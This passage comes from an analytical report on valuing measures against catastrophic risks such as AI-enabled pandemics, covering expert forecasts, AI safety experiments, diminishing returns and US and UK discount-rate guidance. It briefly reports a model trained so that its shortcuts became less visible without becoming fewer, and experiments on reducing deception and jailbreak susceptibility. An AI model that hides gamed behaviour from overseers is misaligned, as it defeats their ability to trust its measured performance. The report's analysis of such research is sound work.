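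This method works because the number of asteroids is roughly fixed, searching for them does not change their orbits, and an asteroid stays in the catalogue once it is found. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have none of these properties. A government could test DNA screening by placing fake orders for dangerous sequences and counting how many the companies stop. But stopping 90% of those orders would not necessarily mean a 90% lower risk of attack, because a determined group can look for a company that does not screen. Developers also keep releasing new AI systems, so testing this year's models does not permanently remove part of the risk.

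### Forecasts with and without safeguards

When nobody can count the threats, researchers can ask specialists to forecast the risk with and without a particular measure. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for epidemics that people cause with the help of AI models, and reported the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Their panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, 59% of the experts had worked both in biosecurity and in biology laboratories, and 78% had doctorates.

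Participants estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability and that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards. The safeguards included keeping the leading AI models proprietary, making them resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

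| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. They remove nearly nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an expected 850 lives a year. At the worldwide VSL of $2.08 million in the 2017 asteroid study, saving those lives would be worth about $1.8 billion a year.

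This is closer to what a benefit-cost analysis needs than almost any other evidence on engineered pandemics, but it does not give a risk reduction per dollar, because the panel's forecasts do not include the cost of the safeguards. Much of that cost, such as researchers' loss of access to open models and delays to some legitimate DNA orders, would not appear in any budget.

The 0.85 points also apply only if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. If that has a 20% chance of happening by 2028, and the safeguards achieve nothing otherwise, the expected risk reduction is 0.17 points. Forecasts of this kind can also attribute the effects of other measures to the one being assessed. A forecaster who hears that major economies have made screening compulsory may conclude that governments are taking biosecurity seriously in other ways too, and lower the risk estimate for that reason.

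There is also some evidence that people's forecasts do not change as the panel's conditional estimates suggest. Most of the 2025 panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If that result raises the risk to 1.5%, later forecasts should be much higher than 0.3%.

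In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast for a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey, although the question now also covered outbreaks with at least $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have known of the o3 result. Still, the unchanged median is a reason to be cautious about treating the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, or the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as a measured effect.

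Parry and colleagues surveyed the same people again after telling them that AI had not significantly helped the trial's beginners. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median forecast rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. These changes are in a sensible direction, but individual forecasts differed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Parry and colleagues report no forecasts about safeguards, so the 2025 estimate of what safeguards achieve still rests on one panel.

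*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers by a different method. It uses a model to convert AI abilities into a yearly probability of an epidemic, which rises from 0.15% to 1.0% and adds about $100 billion a year in expected damage. Its estimates are only partly independent of the 2025 panel's, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for *Dual Use AI Capabilities*.

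### What AI safety experiments measure

In AI safety, researchers can test safety measures experimentally. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures in small models. The failures, which public benchmarks already measure, included deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

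Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers had only one attempt to get their method right. But if AI agents can do this kind of work well, a given budget will buy much more of it.

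A benefit-cost analysis needs to know what a fall in measured failures does to the probability of a catastrophe. A simple version of that link is

**relative risk reduction = fall in measured failures × share of the fall that carries over to dangerous situations × share of the risk from developers who adopt the method × share of their risk that comes from this failure**

Suppose an experiment shows that a method reduces measured deception by 80%, and an optimist and a pessimist both accept this result. They also agree that the developers who adopt the method account for half the risk. The optimist thinks that all of the improvement carries over to dangerous situations and that deception causes half of the risk from these developers, so the relative risk reduction is 20%. The pessimist thinks that only a tenth of the improvement carries over and that deception causes only a tenth of the risk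 from these developers, so the reduction is 0.4%. With a baseline risk of 1% in the hypothetical country, the method is worth $200 billion under the optimist's assumptions and $4 billion under the pessimist's.

The tests by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues on other benchmarks and larger models are evidence that improvements carry over to some new situations. But nobody can safely stage the situations that matter most, in which a highly capable system could do enormous damage. A better test score can also be misleading. In October 2026, Google reported that a training penalty had made a model's shortcuts less visible, but did not show that the model took fewer of them. The model would still have scored better on a benchmark that counted visible shortcuts.

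Researchers could get some evidence on the link between spending and risk by building models with hidden flaws and giving separate teams different budgets to find them. This would measure the detection rate at each level of spending, which is similar to the completeness of an asteroid catalogue. It would not show how often real systems have such flaws or what developers would do after finding one.

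### Average and marginal returns

When analysts lack direct evidence, they often assume a relationship between total spending and risk. Almost all such relationships have diminishing returns, because people tend to do the cheapest and most effective things first. The average effect per dollar can then be far larger than the marginal effect, which is what one more dollar achieves. A government deciding whether to expand a programme needs to know the marginal effect.

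The search systems in NASA's 2003 study show how much the two can differ. The table gives each system's estimated benefit over 20 years. The last column gives the extra benefit over the row above divided by the extra cost.

| Search system | Cost | Benefit | Average benefit per dollar | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing LINEAR telescope (running costs only) | $12.5 million | $3.2 billion | $260 | not applicable |
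| One 1-metre telescope in Hawaii | $31.6 million | $7.4 billion | $234 | $216 |
| Two 4-metre telescopes in Hawaii | $150.4 million | $8.6 billion | $57 | $10 |
| One 1-metre telescope in low Earth orbit | $222.8 million | $9.0 billion | $40 | $6 |
| One 2-metre telescope in a Venus-like orbit | $373.5 million | $9.2 billion | $25 | about $1 |

The most expensive system returns $25 per dollar on average, but the extra $151 million it costs compared with the telescope in low Earth orbit only roughly pays for itself. Applying the average to the extra money would overstate its benefit about twentyfold. Over 100 years, however, the same extra money returns about $20 per dollar, because a more complete catalogue continues to provide benefits long after the survey ends.

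For catastrophes without such data, an analyst can state what share of the risk money could ever remove, and how quickly returns fall. A common formula is

**risk reduction = *s* × *R* × (1 − e<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>)**

*R* is the baseline probability, *s* is the share of it that spending can remove, *x* is total spending, and *k* sets how quickly returns fall. The economist Charles Jones, for example, uses effectiveness parameters in a model of AI risk. The returns below assume that *R* is 1%, *s* is 50% and *k* is $10 billion in the hypothetical country, where a 0.001 percentage point fall in the probability is worth $1 billion.

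| Total spending | Average return per dollar | Return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $48 | $45 |
| $10 billion | $32 | $18 |
| $30 billion | $16 | $2.50 |
| $60 billion | $8 | $0.12 |

At $60 billion, the programme still returns eight times its cost on average, but the government should have stopped at about $39 billion because each dollar beyond that returns less than a dollar.

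Early results can't show where that point is. If *s* were instead 5% and *k* were $1 billion, the first dollars would have exactly the same effect as before, so a small pilot programme would look equally successful in both cases. But once spending reached $5 billion, the next dollar would return $30 with the original figures and 34 cents with the new ones. Even good evidence that a small programme works is therefore only weak support for making it fifty times larger.

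### Problems of unknown difficulty

Some risks might largely disappear if researchers solved a particular problem, such as how to align very capable AI systems. Nobody knows how much work that would take. One way to represent this ignorance is to treat every tenfold range of total cost as equally likely. If people have already spent *x* without solving the problem, and the total cost could be anything up to *H*, the chance that the next dollar solves it is

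**1 / (*x* × ln(*H*/*x*))**

Suppose people have spent $100 million on a problem without solving it, and the total needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between $100 million and $1 trillion. The chance of success then grows with the logarithm of spending. Raising total spending to $1 billion has a 25% chance of solving the problem, and raising it from there to $10 billion adds another 25 percentage points. The next $1 million has a 0.11% chance of solving it. If people have already spent $10 billion without success, the next $1 million has only a 0.002% chance, about one-fiftieth as much.

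Suppose a solution would halve the hypothetical country's 1% baseline risk, a reduction worth $500 billion. The next dollar returns about $540 after $100 million of spending and about $11 after $10 billion. This drop in returns is the usual argument for funding neglected problems, and the argument does not depend much on the upper limit, *H*. Lowering *H* from $1 trillion to $100 billion raises the chance per dollar by only a third when *x* is $100 million.

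The choice of *x* matters much more. An analyst who counts only work labelled as AI safety might put past spending at $100 million, while another who includes relevant work in ordinary AI research might put it at $1 billion. With the second figure, the next dollar is 7.5 times less effective. The model also leaves out the chance that money cannot solve the problem or that the solution will come too late. If there is an even chance that the problem cannot be solved, the return halves. Ten teams working for one year may also achieve less than one team working for ten, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

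### Whether judgement is good enough

All these models require the analyst to choose at least one number by judgement. The best argument for doing so is that officials have to decide anyway. A finance ministry that rejects a programme because nobody can estimate its effect acts as if the effect were too small to justify the cost. If an analyst states a figure, as Shulman and Thornley do for their package of measures, critics can see it and test how the result changes when they change it. The analyst can also use partial evidence, such as a trial of one step in a causal model, that would otherwise not affect the decision.

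The opposing argument is that the figures are so uncertain that an analyst can get almost any answer. The people who know a programme best often want it funded, and no record of outcomes will show that they were too optimistic. Multiplying their guess by a carefully estimated VSL makes the result look more solid than it is. Agreement among forecasters offers only limited reassurance. The range of forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results.

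How much the estimate of baseline risk matters depends on what the safeguards cost. If each life is valued at $2.08 million, halving the risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is worth about $5 million a year at a baseline of 0.005% a year, the lower quartile in the first survey, and about $1 billion a year at the upper quartile of 1%. Safeguards that halve the risk would therefore pass a benefit-cost test at both baselines if they cost $3 million a year, and at neither if they cost $2 billion. These figures assume that preventing deaths is the only benefit and that no outbreak is larger.

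Whether safeguards costing $100 million a year pass a benefit-cost test depends entirely on which forecasters the government believes and whether the safeguards would halve the risk. Another survey of forecasters would probably not settle either question. The government would learn more by testing how many dangerous DNA orders suppliers stop and how easily a buyer can find a supplier that does not check orders.

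## What government guidance tells analysts to do

Governments publish guidance on how to prepare a benefit-cost analysis, which limits the numbers officials can use. For measures against catastrophes, the most important parts cover whether analysts may use expert judgement to estimate a probability, what they should do when nobody agrees on one, and how they should weigh unquantified effects, the benefits and costs that matter but have no number or money value.

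US agencies have had to prepare benefit-cost analyses of major policy decisions for more than 40 years, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a commentary on the US rules. The main legal basis is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, writes the guidance and reviews the analyses. Its Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a requirement for DNA suppliers to screen their customers. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes, such as spending on vaccine research.

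### The 2003 circular on regulation

OMB issued Circular A-4 in 2003, replaced it in 2023 and restored the 2003 version in 2025. In the memo that introduced the 2003 version, OMB listed formal probability analysis for the largest rules as one of the main changes from earlier guidance, and warned that it might return a rule to an agency if the analysis was inadequate.

Under the circular, every analysis should describe the main uncertainties in words. Where these could affect the result, analysts should also vary the uncertain inputs and show how the result changes (sensitivity analysis). For rules with economic effects above $1 billion a year, analysts must also estimate the probabilities of the different possible benefits and costs.

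OMB allows expert judgement in this last kind of analysis. It calls asking experts "a useful way to fill key gaps" and gives the Delphi method as an example. Analysts can ask experts for a probability distribution for each uncertain input and then run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. OMB tells analysts to watch for inputs that tend to be wrong in the same direction, which was also the main difficulty with multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a causal model.

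OMB gives little advice on how many experts to ask, how to test them or how to combine their answers. Some agencies have tried to fill the gap. For example, a draft white paper on uncertainty analysis from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes an appendix on formal, structured elicitation.

For catastrophes, whether a rule crosses the $1 billion threshold can depend on the disputed estimate of how much it reduces the probability. Consider a rule that would cost the hypothetical country used earlier $50 million a year. If the agency estimates that the rule lowers the ten-year probability of the catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, the benefits are about $100 million a year and the formal analysis is optional. At 0.02 points, the benefits are $2 billion a year and the analysis is required. An agency that starts with a low guess may therefore never have to examine it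 properly.

When the science is too uncertain to support any probabilities, OMB lets analysts present a set of plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. It also suggests considering the option of delaying the decision to do more research. The Center for Progressive Reform calls OMB's advice on uncertain catastrophes "vague guidance", which seems fair. Scenarios without probabilities show decision-makers what could happen, but not whether a $1 billion programme is worth its cost. Delay is useful only if research is likely to produce better evidence before the danger arrives.

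OMB tells analysts to use professional judgement for unquantified effects, and to do a threshold analysis (the circular's name for break-even analysis) if those effects are likely to be important. Executive Order 12866 also counts effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency may therefore adopt a rule whose quantified benefits are smaller than its costs, if it can explain why the unquantified benefits make up the difference.

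Two other instructions in the 2003 circular affect the result for a catastrophe. Analysts should normally assume risk neutrality, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. They should also calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate approximates how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and OMB based it on the return on government bonds. The 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment, which society loses if a rule diverts money from that investment.

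### How EPA used expert judgement

The best-known use of elicited judgement in US regulation concerns fine particles, tiny specks of soot and other pollution that people breathe deep into their lungs. Preventing deaths from these particles has accounted for as much as 90% of the monetary benefits in EPA's analyses of air pollution rules. EPA used to base its uncertainty estimates mainly on the statistical error in individual studies, which leaves out the chance that a study is wrong for other reasons, such as poor measurement of people's exposure.

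In 2006, EPA and its contractor interviewed 12 leading specialists. Each gave a probability distribution for how much yearly adult deaths would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. Each also gave the chance that particles cause deaths at all. Ten put it at 90% or more, and the other two at 70% and 35%. On the whole, their central estimates of deaths avoided were higher than those EPA had been using, and their ranges were wider.

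For its 2006 particle standards, EPA reported results separately for each of the 12 experts instead of merging their distributions into one. The estimated yearly benefits in 2020 ranged from under $10 billion to more than $70 billion. The estimated costs were about $5 billion, so the benefits exceeded the costs whichever expert was right. Granger Morgan recommends this procedure when experts hold different theories.

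The case shows that OMB's permission is useful in practice, but global catastrophes are harder to estimate. The specialists had decades of data on people breathing the pollution, and their estimates differed roughly eightfold. In Parry and colleagues' first survey on outbreaks caused by people, the upper quartile was 200 times the lower quartile, so separate results for each expert would often support different decisions.

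Most agencies have done much less. The economists Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley examined 74 EPA analyses from 1982 to 1999 and found that a significant share left out basic information such as net benefits or a comparison with other policies. An agency that leaves out net benefits also cannot report how uncertain they are. Those analyses predate Circular A-4, but better guidance does not guarantee better analysis. *Guidance Is Not Enough* quotes OMB's own warning that nobody can do a good regulatory analysis "according to a formula", and argues that analysts also need judgement, data and resources.

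In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. It had earlier responded to uncertainty about deaths from this pollution by asking experts for probability distributions. If agencies took the 2026 approach to catastrophes, the benefits of preventing them would appear only as unquantified effects.

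### What changed in 2023

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) kept the basic method but changed the discount rates and the treatment of risk. It replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single default of 2%, based on the average after-inflation return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years. A benefit of $1 billion thirty years from now is worth $552 million today at 2%, $412 million at 3%, and $131 million at 7%.

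The default discount rate fell gradually below 2% for the distant future, because nobody knows what the right rate will be. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average discount factor after ten years is 0.825, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.9%. After 100 years the average is 0.211, equivalent to 1.6%. Over a long enough period, the 3% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate approaches 1%.

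The 2023 circular also gave analysts more room to allow for risk aversion. They could replace an uncertain outcome with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed level of consumption that people would value equally. In a standard model, if consumption will be *c*<sub>*i*</sub> with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

**certainty equivalent = (Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *c*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1−*η*</sup>)<sup>1/(1−*η*)</sup>**

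A higher *η* means that an extra dollar loses value faster as people get richer. OMB used 1.4 in its advice on income differences. With that value, the effect of risk aversion depends heavily on how bad the event is.

| Event with a 1% chance | Loss under risk neutrality | Loss with risk aversion (*η* = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 10% | 0.10% of consumption | 0.11% |
| Consumption falls by half | 0.50% | 0.79% |
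| Consumption falls by 90% | 0.90% | 3.7% |

The adjustment is negligible for a mild recession but quadruples the benefit of preventing an economic collapse. But the formula applies to survivors' consumption, not deaths. Most of the benefits in earlier examples come from preventing deaths, so this kind of risk aversion would change them less than the table suggests.

OMB had published a draft in April 2023 for public comment and peer review. Much of the dispute was about discounting and about income weights, which count a dollar as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Critics of the lower discount rate argued that regulation displaces private investment, so society loses the higher return that investment would have earned. OMB raised the default discount rate from 1.7% in the draft to 2% in the final version, and told analysts to account for displaced investment by adjusting the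 costs instead of the discount rate.

The draft's treatment of uncertainty also had opponents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a pro-market advocacy group, devoted its comment to the chapters on uncertainty and distributional effects. Dudley's public comment, since published with a new introduction (Dudley 2025), covered discounting and uncertainty, among other subjects.

Adjusting for risk aversion raises two problems. VSL already reflects how much people dislike a risk to their own lives, so adding a further premium for deaths could count the same preference twice. An agency could also make the adjustment only for the benefits of rules it favours. Neither problem justifies valuing a collapse of the whole economy as many small separate losses, because the people who would normally help each other recover would all be poor at once.

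### The return to the older circulars

The new circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered the rescission on 31 January in Executive Order 14192, which also reinstated the 2003 version and told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one. A rule that reduces catastrophe risk can therefore pass a benefit-cost test by a wide margin and still be subject to a separate limit on regulatory costs.

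The rules for spending changed two months later. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version with immediate effect and reinstated the version of October 1992. This raised the default discount rate for most federal investments from 3.1% to 7%. The change lowers the present value of a preparedness programme's benefits by 31% if they arrive in ten years and by 67% if they arrive in thirty.

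OMB's 1992 guidance is less favourable to expert judgement than its 2003 circular on regulation. In the 1992 guidance, OMB tells analysts that "objective estimates of probabilities should be used whenever possible", and suggests insurance payments as one source. That source is unavailable for human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, which insurance markets do not price. But "whenever possible" leaves room for subjective estimates where objective ones do not exist, and the guidance does not forbid eliciting them from experts.

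Analysts can still account for risk aversion after the return to the older circulars. The 2003 circular allows them to depart from risk neutrality if they explain why, and the 1992 circular allows certainty equivalents in some cases. But without the method and justification in the 2023 revision, they have to defend the choice themselves. Losing the revision's discount rates matters much more to anyone proposing measures against long-term risks, because analysts have less freedom to change those rates.

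### Directions on unlikely scenarios

Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025), allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Its main example is a climate scenario that assumes very high future coal use, which agencies had presented as likely. The order also requires agencies to acknowledge uncertainty and document how it carries through their models.

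The order does not define "highly unlikely". If an agency applied the term to any event with a low yearly probability, it would exclude most of the benefit of preventing catastrophes. Going by Madhav and colleagues' simulation, leaving out the rare pandemics that kill more than 50 million people would omit about two thirds of the benefit of a measure that works equally well against pandemics of every size.

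A more sensible reading is that agencies should not treat an unlikely scenario as if it were certain or typical. An expected-value calculation avoids this by giving an outcome with a 0.1% probability a weight of 0.1%. OMB's 1992 circular draws a similar distinction by letting analysts report worst-case estimates in addition to expected values only if they give a reason and describe the bias. An extinction scenario is also relevant to a decision about a measure meant to prevent extinction. Even so, officials who want to avoid a dispute now have a reason to leave such scenarios out.

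### The UK's Green Book

The UK government's main guidance, *The Green Book (2026)*, covers both spending and regulation. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, rewrote and shortened it in February. Government departments must follow it when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury wants analysts to express effects in money where possible, then in other numbers, and in words only when the evidence supports neither.

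Analysts must base every stage of an appraisal on evidence, but HM Treasury accepts that the evidence is often incomplete or inconclusive. The evidence can come from existing research or from research that a department commissions for the appraisal. A structured elicitation of expert judgment could reasonably count as commissioned research, provided that the department explains where the uncertainty comes from.

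UK analysts must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful, by raising their estimates of costs and project lengths and lowering their estimates of benefits. For a measure against a catastrophe, they would lower the estimated risk reduction. Departments can normally measure optimism bias by comparing past forecasts with results, but for a prevented catastrophe they would have to judge the size of the correction too.

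HM Treasury also expects analysts to calculate switching values, its name for break-even values. If a £1 billion programme has estimated benefits of £3 billion, the switching value for the risk reduction is a third of the original estimate. A minister can then ask whether the estimate might be three times too high, which is easier to judge than whether it is exactly right.

Some benefits have no money value, and HM Treasury gives effects on national security as an example. For these, analysts can compare the cost of different ways of achieving the same benefit. Suppose one programme lowers the probability of an attack by 0.001 percentage points for £1 billion, and another lowers it by 0.0005 percentage points for £600 million. The second costs £1.2 billion per 0.001 points, so the first is better value. Analysts can make this comparison without a VSL or an estimate of the damage, but it cannot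 show whether either programme is worth its cost.

HM Treasury has become less strict about benefit-cost ratios (benefits divided by costs). Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* quotes the new rule that a proposal with a ratio "of less than one may still represent value for money". Officials must also consider effects without a money value, risk, and who gains and loses. This approach helps a programme whose main benefit is an unquantified fall in catastrophe risk, but it also makes it easier for ministers to approve a weak programme by citing a catastrophe whose probability nobody has estimated.

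The rule on time horizons is less noticeable than the advice on uncertainty but could matter more. HM Treasury sets a horizon of ten years for regulations and most other proposals, and 30 or 60 years for buildings and infrastructure. Departments can agree a longer period with the Treasury for vaccination programmes and research. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected most of this century's risk of an AI catastrophe to come after 2050, so an appraisal that stopped after ten years could leave out most of the risk that a lasting safety measure would reduce.

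Under the other rule, analysts should not consider changes in GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect it and nobody can reliably measure the difference. This makes sense for a road bypass, but a severe pandemic would do much of its economic damage by shrinking the whole economy, and an analyst would have to express that damage as losses to households, businesses and public services. HM Treasury also counts only the value to UK residents, who make up less than 1% of the people a global catastrophe would threaten.

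### An allowance for catastrophes in the discount rate

The UK discount rate has for years included a number for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published alongside the February Green Book, builds the rate from four parts:

**discount rate = *δ* + *L* + *μg* = 0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%**

Here *δ* is people's impatience, and *L* is the allowance for catastrophic risk. The last term reflects the assumption that people will be richer in future and so will value an extra pound less. In that term, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *μ* is how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises.

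A discount rate can include a risk because probabilities multiply over time. If there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster will destroy a project's benefits, the chance that they still exist after *t* years is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>. Multiplying the benefits in year *t* by this probability has almost the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate.

It would be a mistake to read *L* as the UK government's estimate of the risk of extinction, even though HM Treasury calls it a value for "the probability of catastrophic risk". A 1% yearly risk would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century. That yearly risk is 870 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit for natural causes, and implies far more risk by 2100 than either group in the tournament expected.

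*L* covers a mixture of risks. HM Treasury's example is disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project, which could ruin one investment and leave most of the country unharmed. *L* also includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, say it combines existential risk, individuals' risk of death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". The Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a separate figure of 0.1% a year for extinction.

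HM Treasury explains that a high value of the allowance, *L*, implies that society should consume more in the near term because of the danger ahead. A higher *L* also reduces the value the formula assigns to any future benefit, which oddly includes the benefit of making the future less dangerous.

A policy that reduces catastrophic risk should also lower the discount rate that analysts use to appraise it. If *L* really were the yearly chance of losing all future benefits, and a policy cut it from 1.0% to 0.9%, the discount rate would fall from 3.5% to 3.4%. A project that yields £1 billion a year for 30 years would rise in value from £18.4 billion to £18.6 billion, and every other project of that length would also gain 1.3%. An appraisal that keeps the rate fixed omits these gains.

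However, an analyst should not simply add them to the formula's other benefits. People pay to reduce their risk of death partly to enjoy future consumption, so the VSL already includes some of the same value. The cleaner solution is to take catastrophe risk out of the discount rate and estimate the catastrophe's probability directly.

### The 2026 review

HM Treasury commissioned two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the discount rate in December 2025, after HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) traced the need for one to several stakeholders' concerns about discounting. They reported in June 2026. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% addition "with a very different conceptual justification". Their version of the calculation starts with a rate for benefits that carry no risk:

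**risk-free rate = *δ* + *μg* + *R* = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%**

The new term, *R*, is a negative adjustment for rare economic disasters. If people might become much poorer, they have a reason to save now, so future benefits become more valuable. The old argument was that catastrophes make the future less valuable. Both arguments can hold, but for different events. The old one applies when a disaster leaves nobody to use a bridge, which makes the bridge worthless. The new one applies when people survive but are poorer, and so value what they still have more.

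Freeman and Groom compared their result with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2%. They then raised it to 3% to account for systematic risk, because most public projects yield the most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

Freeman and Groom propose an exception for "social insurance", meaning projects that deliver most when society is in severe decline, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects they would subtract 0.5 percentage points instead of adding 1, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. A department would have to persuade HM Treasury that its project qualifies.

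Preparedness fits this description better than prevention. A stock of vaccines is useful during a pandemic, when people are worse off, whereas a measure that stops a pandemic from starting leaves no bad period in which to observe its benefit. But the reason for the lower rate still applies to prevention, because society would have been poorer without the measure. The reference to averting attacks suggests Freeman and Groom would include prevention.

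The table shows what the various rates do to a benefit of 1,000 million in either currency.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Present value if 10 years away | Present value if 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US circulars of 1992 and 2003 | 508 million | 131 million |
| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | 709 million | 356 million |
| 3% | UK from October 2026, and the lower rate in the US circular of 2003 | 744 million | 412 million |
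| 2% | US circular of 2023, now rescinded | 820 million | 552 million |
| 1.5% | Proposed UK rate for social insurance | 862 million | 640 million |

The UK already discounted effects on health and life at 1.5% before the review, so the proposed exception would matter most for economic damage. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate and instead let the money value of health grow by perhaps 2% a year. If analysts combined that growth with the 1.5% rate for social insurance, preventing a death twenty years from now would be worth about 10% more than preventing one today. This may be defensible if people in the future are richer and willing to pay more for safety, but it would be a large change from current practice.

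The government accepted the main recommendation, to cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The chancellor, John Healey, announced the cut in the Budget, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. The new headline rate does not by itself allow a department to use 1.5% for a pandemic programme.

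The cut has little effect on most analyses of catastrophes. It raises the value of a benefit by 5% if the benefit is 10 years away and by 16% if it is 30 years away.

### What the analyst still has to decide

The US and UK texts give similar answers to the three questions, although the American ones are more explicit about probabilities.

| | US regulations (2003 Circular A-4) | UK (2026 Green Book) |
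|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement about a probability | allowed, and recommended for filling gaps | compatible with the rules on evidence |
| Probability analysis | required above $1 billion a year | analysts must assess risk and uncertainty in every proposal |
| No agreed probability | scenarios without probabilities, or delay for research | sensitivity analysis and switching values |
| Important unquantified effects | threshold analysis and professional judgement | description, counts or cost comparisons, then a balanced judgement |

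An analyst in either country can therefore use the kinds of evidence that researchers have gathered on biological and AI risk. The harder choices are how to combine experts' estimates and which experts to ask. In the earlier example of five experts, the method of combining their estimates determined whether a $1 billion programme passed the test. OMB's emphasis on expected values supports using the mean, but an analyst could still defend the median. OMB does not settle which experts to ask either, and Grace and colleagues' survey and the tournament show how much that choice matters.

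The guidance also applies only once somebody has proposed a measure. A US agency that drafts a screening rule for DNA orders has to analyse the rule's costs and benefits, and OMB can send the analysis back. If the agency never drafts the rule, it doesn't have to do the analysis, even if the expected loss from doing nothing is far larger than the cost of the rule.

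## Comparing options when no probability is agreed

An agency drafting a rule against a catastrophe may find that its experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 200 or more, or that some experts refuse to give one. This is deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Decision theorists have developed several ways to choose a policy under these conditions. All of them leave out a probability at some point in the analysis, but most require the analyst to make the missing judgement at another step.

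### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis turns the benefit formula around. The analyst sets the benefit equal to the cost and solves for the number that nobody knows:

**required risk reduction = cost / (people at risk × share killed × VSL × discount factor)**

In the hypothetical country, the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, so a $1 billion programme has to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points to break even. If the catastrophe would strike ten years from now, discounting raises the required reduction to 0.0013 points at 3% a year, or 0.002 points at 7%. Someone then has to judge whether the programme would achieve that reduction.

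It is sometimes easy to judge whether an option would break even. Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021), in *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describe a study of protective clothing for people who fight wildfires. The analysts found that the clothing would pay for itself if it cut the risk of injury and death by 3.4%, which they considered to be at the very low end of what was plausible. Baxter and colleagues warn that break-even analysis works best when only one number is missing.

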